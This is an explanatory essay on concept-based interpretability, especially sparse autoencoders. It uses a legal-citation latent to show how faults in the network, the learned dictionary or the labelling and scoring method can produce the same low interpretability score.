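# When a concept in a neural network cannot be interpreted: telling faults of the model, the concept dictionary and the labelling method apart

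## How a concept-based explanation is made and where it can fail

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that input, called its activations. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but a radiologist could not work out from several thousand of them why the network graded a knee x-ray as severe arthritis. Concept-based explanations restate the activations in terms that people already use, such as "bone spur" or "legal citation". Here, a concept is a property of inputs that a person could in principle recognise and name. Definitions vary, but Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that most work on vision networks uses the definition closest to everyday language,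 a notion that people can describe in words.

A concept-based explanation is made in several steps. First, the network produces activations. These are then redescribed using a concept dictionary, a set of units that people choose or an algorithm learns from data. Each unit of a learned dictionary is called a latent. It has a direction in the space of activations and a strength on each input, which is zero for most inputs. An explainer, either a person or a language model, looks at inputs on which the latent is active and writes a label for it. A scorer, also either a person or a language model, tests how well the label predicts where the latent is active. The interpretation method consists of the explainer, the scorer and the examples they see.

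Suppose a language model reads court opinions, and one latent in a middle layer seems to respond to legal citations such as "Marbury v. Madison, 5 U.S. 137 (1803)". If every step works, the latent is active on these citations and almost nowhere else, the explainer writes "citations of court cases", and the scorer can use those words alone to pick out the passages where the latent is active. If the score is low, the fault may lie in the network, the dictionary or the labelling.

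### Dictionaries that people choose

The older methods start from a list of concepts and look for them in the network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they took the image regions where its activation fell in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. They divided the area the two sets of regions shared by the total area they covered, and counted the neuron as a detector for the concept if this score passed 0.04. That threshold is low, but they found that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

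A neuron that matches a sensible concept scores badly if the concept is missing from the fixed list, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged. In the lowest layer of one network, among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 82 per cent of the labels written by other people but only 37 per cent of the method's labels. The list had too few of the colours and textures that low layers respond to. In the highest layer they tested, where objects and their parts dominate, the figures were closer, at 91 and 71 per cent.

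With concept activation vectors, a concept no longer has to match a single neuron. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept with examples, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures for comparison. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary serves as the direction for "striped". The method then nudges the activations of zebra pictures along that direction and records the fraction of pictures for which the network's "zebra" output rises. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose fraction differed reliably from one half.

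Both methods examine a network after training and depend on it having learned the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to predict a list of named concepts from the input, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a wrong "bone spur" prediction and see how the grade changes. On a bird-identification task with 112 attributes, the bottleneck networks got about 3 per cent of the attributes wrong. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations to predict a concept from labelled examples) got about 9 per cent wrong on an ordinary network. So the ordinary network represented the attributes less accurately, at least in any form that a linear probe can detect.

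A unit assigned to a concept in advance can also carry other information. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe concept leakage, in which a concept's value includes other information that helps with the final answer. They also cite work in which a bottleneck network kept giving values for a concept after the experimenters had masked the part of the image that contained it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes newer bottleneck networks in which a language model writes the concept list. This saves labour, but a machine-written list can have gaps too.

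### Dictionaries learned from data

Researchers developed learned dictionaries because they had found that many neurons make no sense on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to request a web page. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

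The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. A space of n dimensions fits at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n. Concepts whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. If the direction for legal citations has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for Bible verses, a citation with strength 8 also registers as a Bible verse with strength 0.8. When concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, these false readings stay small and a later layer can filter them out.

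In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Even in principle, a network can gain only so much this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a concept in superposition is useful only to the extent that something can read its value back despite the interference.

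If concepts are sparse, overlapping directions, then the natural tool is one that searches for sparse, overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active latents at a time. Write *x* for the activations on one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder computes a strength for each latent *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

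Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and the maximum sets every negative value to zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

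The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the loss without making anything sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to compensate. The loss does not measure whether the latents correspond to concepts. The hope that they will rests on the idea that the sparsest good description of the activations is also the one the network uses to compute.

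The hope has some support. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this form of the equations to train dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One latent was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. But the fewer than 300 latents active on an average token accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35 per cent outside the dictionary. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 per cent of latents never became active over ten million tokens. Rarer concepts had their own latent only in larger dictionaries, and the researchers called their set of latents incomplete.

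Concept-based explanations often also assume that concepts are directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of this assumption, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Several language models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers they use in addition on a spiral. An SAE can only use straight directions, so it would have to split such a circle into pieces. The weak form still stands, but it does not guarantee that the next concept one looks for will be a direction.

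The same survey describes a case that shows why we should be cautious about concluding that a network lacks a concept. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. When the probes predicted whether each disc was black or white, they were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network did represent the board, but the researchers had first looked for each disc's colour instead of its owner.

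### Labels and scores

Concepts chosen in advance already have labels, but a learned dictionary has none, and one with millions of latents is too large to label by hand. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and score the labels. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all the text that their labels described and on nothing else, and found high error rates even for the most confident of these labels.

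Later work applied the procedure to SAE latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first record where each latent is active over ten million tokens of text. They then show the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed, and ask it for a short description. They give the scorer this description and new snippets, and can set it any of several tests.

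Simulation is the oldest method of scoring a label. The scorer uses the label to predict how active the unit will be on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that units are active so rarely that random text would contain almost no passages that activate them, so the usual test mixes random passages with those on which the unit was most active.

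Detection asks an easier question. The scorer sees a whole snippet and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. Fuzzing marks certain tokens in the snippet, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens are what the label describes. Both tests use snippets where the latent is active and snippets where it is not, and a common summary is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active snippets accepted} + \text{share of inactive snippets rejected})$$

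Random guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues recommend using detection and fuzzing together, because a label can name the right tokens but miss the context. For our citation latent, the label "the abbreviation U.S." might score well under fuzzing but worse under detection, because it fits a snippet about U.S. foreign policy as well as it fits a citation.

Suppose the scorer tests the label "citations of court cases" on 50 active and 50 inactive snippets. If it accepts 47 of the active snippets and rejects 48 of the inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.94 + 0.96)/2, or 0.95. If it accepts only 15 of the active snippets and still rejects 48 of the inactive ones, the score drops to 0.63. Any of the following would produce that same score.

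### The citation latent goes wrong

Suppose the network never learned to tell a legal citation from a catalogue number or a hockey score. All three shift its activations in the same direction, and nothing else in the activations separates them. The latent accurately reflects this mixture. Most of its strongest examples happen to be citations, so the explainer labels it "citations of court cases", but 35 of the 50 test snippets are something else. This is a model fault, meaning that the network lacks the concept or represents it in a form that no single readable unit could capture.

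Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation why training can favour such mixtures. In their example, one neuron can only fire or stay silent, and exactly one of four equally common concepts, A to D, is present at a time. Each concept determines a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network can predict the next word with certainty when A is present, but otherwise three words are equally likely, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two words are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that mixes two concepts therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

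In a dictionary fault, the network represents the concept but the dictionary omits, merges or splits it. Suppose instead that the network has a clean direction for legal citations and another for Bible verses, but the SAE is too small to give each its own latent. Training then settles on one latent pointing between them. Of the 50 active snippets, 15 are legal citations and the rest are Bible references. Splitting can be the hardest of these faults to notice. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes latents that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which a different latent is active. A citation latent that was inactive on all citations to one federal court's cases would probably still score well, since the inactive snippets would seldom include one of the missing citations.

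In a labelling fault, the network and the dictionary are both fine. The latent is active on citations from every court, but the explainer was given only the strongest examples, all from the Supreme Court, and wrote "citations of U.S. Supreme Court decisions". Using this label, the scorer rejects the 35 snippets from lower courts. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples tended to be too narrow, while labels written from examples spread evenly over all strengths could be too vague to mean much. They also found a latent that had no simple description in terms of its input text but clearly made the model produce words about reputation.

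A correct label can also get a wrong score, which counts as a labelling fault. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small and found that the inactive snippets had more marked tokens than the active ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when it was told how many marks the inactive snippets had, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen did not find that this changed the ranking of the latents, so it may affect only the level of the scores, but people use that level to decide whether a latent is uninterpretable.

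Current schemes for sorting failures do not always separate these causes. Kim and colleagues divide failures into those that come from the SAE and those that come from the explainer, and they attribute a latent that is active on a jumble of unrelated text to the SAE. That will often be correct, but the latent that mixed citations with hockey scores would also be attributed to the SAE, and retraining the SAE would not fix it.

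A low score can also occur when neither the network nor the dictionary is at fault. The latent might be active on some citations and some Bible verses because they share a property that helps to predict the next word but that no lawyer or linguist has ever named. OpenAI allowed for this possibility in 2023, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such concepts will become more common as machines grow more capable. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and which nobody has yet traced to a general idea. It is hard to prove that a jumble of examples hides such a concept, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, and four top grandmasters learned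 to use them. A jumble of examples and a poor score are therefore not enough to blame the network or the dictionary, because people may just lack a word for the concept.

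## Theory: why different faults look the same

The citation latent can have a balanced accuracy of 0.63 because the network confuses citations with hockey scores, because the dictionary merges them with Bible verses, or because the label covers only Supreme Court citations. Algebra shows why these faults can produce the same score and why testing more snippets would not tell them apart.

Let *p* be the share of the latent's active snippets that fit the label, and *q* the share of inactive snippets that fit it. The scorer accepts a snippet that fits with probability *s*, and one that does not fit with probability *u*. If these probabilities are the same for active and inactive snippets, the expected score is

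$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s-u)(p-q)$$

The first bracket measures the scorer's skill, which is 1 if it makes no mistakes and 0 if it guesses. The second measures how well the label separates the active snippets from the inactive ones. The test measures only the product of the two. For the citation latent, the scorer accepted 15 of 50 active snippets and 2 of 50 inactive ones. A perfect scorer would produce these counts if 30 per cent of the active snippets and 4 per cent of the inactive ones fitted the label. The same counts could also occur when the latent and label are perfect but the scorer is bad, recognising only 30 per cent of the citations and accepting 4 per cent of everything else.

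One can measure *s* − *u* separately, by giving the scorer snippets that people have already sorted. But *p* − *q* still has several possible causes. The network determines which inputs produce similar activations, the dictionary determines which activations make the latent active, and the label determines which inputs count as a fit. The score is therefore a function of four things,

$$S = g(M, D, \ell, r)$$

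for a network *M*, a dictionary *D*, a label ℓ and a scorer *r*, and one equation cannot fix four unknowns. Extra snippets make the value of *S* more precise without adding an equation.

The same problem arises when a concept seems to have no latent. If someone searches a dictionary for legal citations and finds nothing, the network may never have learned the concept. But the concept may also have been too rare in the SAE's training text to get its own latent, the SAE may have split it across several latents, or the latent may exist under a label that nobody would think to search for.

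### A perfect dictionary can contain unreadable latents

The architecture of a network can prevent it from using a readable quantity as a single unit. The clearest case is a language model with only one layer, and a dictionary for the neurons just before the output. Apart from a normalisation step, each latent then has a linear effect on the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities for the next token. Take two possible next words, "dark" and "light". If a latent has strength *a*, then

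$$\frac{P(\text{dark})}{P(\text{light})} = e^{\,c + k a}$$

where *c* comes from everything else in the network and *k* is the latent's effect on the logit for "dark" minus its effect on the logit for "light". As *a* increases, the ratio rises all the way if *k* is positive and falls all the way if *k* is negative. It cannot fall and then rise.

Now suppose that a story makes the time of day clear and continues "Outside it was". At midnight "dark" is much more likely than "light", at noon much less likely, and by the next midnight much more likely again. The hour is about as readable as a quantity can be, but no latent whose strength rises with the hour can produce this pattern alone. Two latents can. Let *t* be the hour, from 0 to 24. The first latent has strength *t* and *k* = −0.5. The second has strength 0 until noon and *t* − 12 afterwards, with *k* = 1. If *c* is 3, the logarithm of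 the ratio is

$$3 - 0.5\,t + \max(0,\; t - 12)$$

This equals 3 at midnight, −3 at noon and 3 at the next midnight, so "dark" goes from 20 times as likely as "light" to one-twentieth as likely and back.

Both latents are most active on stories set just before midnight, so an explainer would probably label both "late at night". But the first latent makes the network more likely to write "light". Anyone who tested its label by turning the latent up would suspect the dictionary or the explainer, though neither would be at fault.

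Linearity forces the network to spread the hour over more than one latent, but those latents can still be readable. The network could instead use one latent for darkness before dawn and another for darkness after dusk, for example. A deeper network also has later layers that can turn the hour into "darkness" before the output, so the constraint matters most in shallow networks and last layers. The calculation shows that a perfect dictionary *can* have unreadable latents, but not how many of the unreadable latents in real dictionaries are of this kind.

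Curved representations cause a similar difficulty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments on the language model Llama-3.1-8B in which SAEs used far more latents to cover a curved concept than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries contained some latents that responded to particular decades and others that responded to particular final digits. Whether this is a fault of the model or of the dictionary depends on what counts as a unit. If every unit must be a straight direction, no single readable unit could capture the years, so the fault is in the model. If a unit may be a group of directions, a suitable unit exists and the SAE failed to provide it, so the fault is in the dictionary.

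### How the sparsity penalty hides a concept

A dictionary can also be wrong even when the network's concepts are clean. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies pairs of concepts in which one, the child, never occurs without the other, the parent. For example, citations of U.S. Tax Court cases are a child of legal citations. Suppose the network represents "legal citation" by the direction (1, 0) and "Tax Court" by (0, 1). A Tax Court citation then gives the activations (1, 1), because it is both, and any other legal citation gives (1, 0).

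The natural dictionary has one latent for each direction. On a Tax Court citation both latents are active with strength 1, and the sparsity penalty, which adds up each latent's strength times the length of its direction, is 2. A second dictionary replaces the child's direction with (1, 1), the sum of the parent's and child's directions. This latent can by itself reconstruct a Tax Court citation, so the citation latent can stay inactive and the penalty falls to the length of (1, 1), about 1.41. Since both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, the second has the lower loss for any positive weight on the penalty.

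An SAE can reach this solution gradually. For any δ between 0 and 1, let the two directions be (1, 0) and (δ, 1), with strengths 1 − δ and 1 on a Tax Court citation. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the penalty is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. Training that starts from the natural dictionary therefore moves away from it. The latent that people would label "legal citation" ends up inactive on every Tax Court citation, because the child's latent has absorbed the concept there. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

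As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, a calculation of this kind compares only one family of dictionaries, so it does not show that the best dictionary overall has absorbed anything. Dorrell (2026) later proved a more general result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, for an idealised SAE that always finds the best strengths for each input, with a penalty proportional to strength (an L1 penalty). At any optimum, even a local one, no latent can be active only when another is, unless the two point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for all legal citations and a separate one for Tax Court citations.

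Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, that seemed to track words starting with S. It agreed well with a linear probe for that property, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was active about five times as strongly. Switching it off sharply reduced the network's preference for S when asked for the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The network had therefore represented the concept on this word, but the dictionary had put it in a different latent.

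This is good evidence about one latent. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, but only for first letters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts the highest average rates at about 35 per cent and notes that these depend on thresholds set by hand. I would not assume the same rate for legal citations.

Absorption is easy to mistake for a labelling fault. Random inactive snippets seldom reveal the gap, but if a tester picks inactive snippets that resemble the active ones, Tax Court citations turn up among them. The scorer accepts these citations, so *q* rises and the score falls, as would happen if the label were too broad. An explainer could raise the score by writing "legal citations, except those of Tax Court cases". That label would be accurate, but it would describe a category that the SAE created and that neither lawyers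 nor the network use.

### How the wrong sparsity setting mixes concepts

Anyone training an SAE has to choose how many latents should be active on an average token, a number called L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the wrong L0 produces the wrong latents, so L0 is not a free choice between sparser descriptions and better reconstruction, although it is often treated as one.

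An example with two concepts shows why. Concept A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0, 1). One token in ten contains only A, one in ten only B, one in ten both, and the rest neither. If the SAE may use only one latent per token, the true dictionary reconstructs A and B perfectly when they occur alone, but drops one of them when they occur together, which gives a squared error of 1. If the latent for B is tilted by 32 degrees towards A, the error on tokens with only B rises from 0 to 0.28, but the error on tokens with both falls from 1 to 0.10. Since these two kinds of token are equally common, the mixed latent gives a much lower total error. It is also most active when both concepts are present, so an explainer who saw only its strongest examples would label it as a combination of A and B.

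Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were present on average. When they allowed only 5 active latents, their trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, but every latent in the SAE mixed concepts. An SAE with 18 active latents also contained mixtures, though many of its latents were correct. Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

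Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, but here that plot would lead them to reject the true dictionary. The paper's alternative is to measure how strongly the latents' directions overlap with arbitrary activations. A clean latent should be nearly perpendicular to most inputs, whereas a mixed one overlaps with any input that contains one of the concepts it mixes. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, it pointed to the L0 at which small groups of latents also worked best as probes. Nobody knows the true L0 of Gemma-2-2B, so this evidence is indirect, as is the evidence for the paper's conclusion that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If that conclusion is right, many latents that look like evidence of a confused network result from the L0 chosen when training the SAE.

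### When human concepts contradict each other

People also leave concepts out of the dictionaries they write by hand, and the gap can make the concepts they did include seem to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but a diver who descends gets closer to both. To someone without the concept of depth, this looks like a faulty instrument or a network that confuses north with south.

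The formal test uses the directions of two human concepts, taken from a concept bottleneck network, and a third direction that an SAE learned without labels. Write $Z_{12}$ for the similarity between the two human concepts, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the similarity of the SAE's direction to each. The three directions are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

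The two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{12}$ is negative. Depth opposes both of them, so $S_1 S_2$ is positive, and the signs differ.

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure for this purpose. Parisini and colleagues instead weight directions by how much they affect the network's prediction on inputs where the network is unsure of the answer. They ran 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, where depth has no effect on the two distances. The weighted measure showed significantly more frustration on the round Earth (p = 0.005), while cosine similarity showed no significant difference (p = 0.12).

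In the simulation, frustration reveals a dictionary fault because the network represents depth and the human list omits it. With a real network, the test also depends on the SAE being right. Suppose the two human concepts have a similarity of −0.2, and an SAE with too low an L0 merges them into one latent that points along their sum. That latent has a similarity of 0.63 to each concept, so the three directions count as frustrated even though the human list is complete. A frustrated triplet shows that the two dictionaries disagree, but further evidence is needed to tell which one is wrong.

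### Is there a correct dictionary to find?

Calling a dictionary faulty seems to require a correct one to compare it with. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. When they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. They also trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first, and many of these directions broke down into combinations of the second SAE's latents. They advise researchers to look for a different method or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

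I find the evidence that small SAEs are incomplete more convincing than the evidence that the directions in large ones can be broken down. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the second SAE explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it was trained on. It also worked only on the directions themselves, and a direction can be close to a sum of other directions without the network treating it as a sum.

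*Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE's latents are not uniquely determined even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity. In the Tax Court example, we can keep the citation direction (1, 0) but replace (0, 1) with (−1, 1). A Tax Court citation is then 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1). The reconstruction is still exact, and the same two latents are active as in the natural dictionary. An L1 penalty would break the tie, but it would favour the dictionary with absorption.

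Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for a correct dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most *K* directions from a set of *M*, that no small group of these directions nearly cancels out, and that every combination of *K* concepts occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, any exact dictionary that has *M* directions, uses at most *K* at a time and meets the same condition on cancellation must be the same dictionary, up to the order of its entries. Every exact dictionary must sometimes use at least *K* directions at once, and one with fewer than *M* directions must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

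Parent and child concepts violate the last assumption, since no text contains a Tax Court citation without containing a legal citation. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. A large enough dictionary still has latents that are active on nearly the right inputs for both parent and child, but their directions are no longer unique, as in the dictionary with (−1, 1). This weaker result may be enough for labelling, because a label describes when a latent is active.

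Under the theory, larger SAEs should keep the concepts of smaller ones and add rarer ones. A test of this used SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

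These results make it hard to maintain that SAE latents are arbitrary. But a match only required a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and roughly 30 per cent of the directions still failed to match. SAEs can also agree because they share a distortion. If the training objective produces absorption in one of them, it will tend to do so in the others. (Agreement between SAEs that differ only in their random seed raises the same question.)

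Dorrell and Peng and colleagues appear to disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow. Dorrell shows that an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty keeps splitting concepts until it has a latent for every separate ray of data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a consistent example, in which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, even though the data consisted of just two round clouds of points. But in the embedding experiments, large SAEs were best at recovering both parents and children. The latent for words that begin with "a" got worse at first as the SAEs grew, then recovered.

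I think most of the disagreement comes from the training objective. An L1 penalty applies to all activity, whereas the SAEs in the embedding experiments could use a fixed number of latents without penalty. With a limit of two active latents, the natural Tax Court dictionary and the one with absorption have the same loss. With a limit of one, the dictionary with absorption has the lower loss, and with an L1 penalty it always does. This would explain why the dip in the "a" latent disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. It does not fully fit Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE does not get rid of absorption. Either way, splitting is weak evidence about how the network itself organises its concepts.

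Whether a dictionary is right also depends on the text it is applied to. Dorrell used the optimality condition to check an SAE for GPT-2 small, comparing 3,700 of its latents in pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used to train the SAE, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent responded to islands and beaches in ordinary prose and to nested indentation in code. If an explainer had labelled this latent correctly from prose alone, a scorer who saw only code would still have rejected the label.

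Even if a unique dictionary exists for the activations, it may not be the one a user wants. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* observes, a network can itself merge concepts that usually occur together. A merged latent then describes the network correctly, although it does not match any list of the concepts in the data. So I would define a dictionary as faulty for a given purpose when its units lack a distinction that the user needs and the network's activations carry. This definition works whether or not a unique dictionary exists, but the user has to say in advance which distinctions matter and what counts as a unit. If the network separates legal citations from Bible verses, a latent that merges them is faulty for a lawyer looking for cases but works well for an editor who only wants to know whether a passage cites a source.

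## Synthetic activations with known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model to check an SAE's latents against. Researchers therefore make synthetic activations from concepts they define. They choose a list of directions, one per concept, and randomly select which concepts are present on each input. They then multiply the direction of each present concept by a random strength and add up the results. They train the SAE only on these sums and can then check its latents against the list.

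No network produced the activations, so the model cannot be at fault. The concepts are directions without verbal labels, so there can be no labelling or scoring errors either. If no latent matches a known concept, the fault is in the dictionary.

### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 concepts, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each input. In one version, every concept was equally common. In the other, the most common concepts appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, because real dictionaries also have a long tail of rare latents. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so neither too small a dictionary nor a wrong L0 could explain a failure.

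They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

This is 1 if the SAE rebuilds every activation exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average activation. For recovery, they took each true direction $f_i$ and found the latent direction $d_j$ closest to it:

$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

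The four types of SAE in the test limit latent activity in different ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations on its own.

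When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concept directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. When concept frequencies had a long tail, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. The concepts they recovered were almost all common ones.

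An SAE could explain much of the variance in activations without a single correct direction in its dictionary. Suppose all 3,200 latents pointed in random directions. The latent closest to any given activation would typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with it and account for about 12 per cent of its squared length. If each further latent removed the same share of what was left, 20 latents would account for 93 per cent. The real figure could still be large, but it would be lower than this because later latents would each remove a smaller share and an SAE's encoder has to choose all its latents in one pass.

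Rare concepts also contribute little to the variance. In the long-tailed data, the most common 8 per cent of concepts supply more than half of the variance, and the rarest half supply less than 1 per cent. An SAE could miss the 1,600 rarest concepts and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. If legal citations were among the rare concepts, giving them a latent would barely change the reconstruction error.

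Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on how many latents can be active, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the advantage disappeared on real activations, where TopK SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones. TopK can also fail on synthetic data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 768 dimensions and about 60 concepts active at a time, all equally frequent. The average cosine similarity between latents and true directions, paired one to one, fell from 0.98 with 3,072 concepts to 0.18 with 12,288. The larger set has 16 concepts per dimension, half as many as in the experiment where TopK succeeded, so this ratio alone does not predict when TopK will fail.

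### Wrong directions or wrong strengths

A dictionary fault can lie in the latents' directions or in the encoder, which may assign the wrong strengths to latents with correct directions. Choi and colleagues separated these faults by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and optimising the strengths for each input. For an ordinary SAE trained on 3,072 concepts, whose directions were nearly all correct, the correlation between estimated and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE trained on 12,288 concepts, it stayed at 0.02, because optimising the strengths cannot correct wrong directions.

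Choi and colleagues then optimised the strengths throughout training and made some further changes to keep the latents distinct. This recovered almost all the directions and strengths in each of 16 synthetic settings. The data therefore contained enough information to find the concepts, so the earlier failures came from the way SAEs train.

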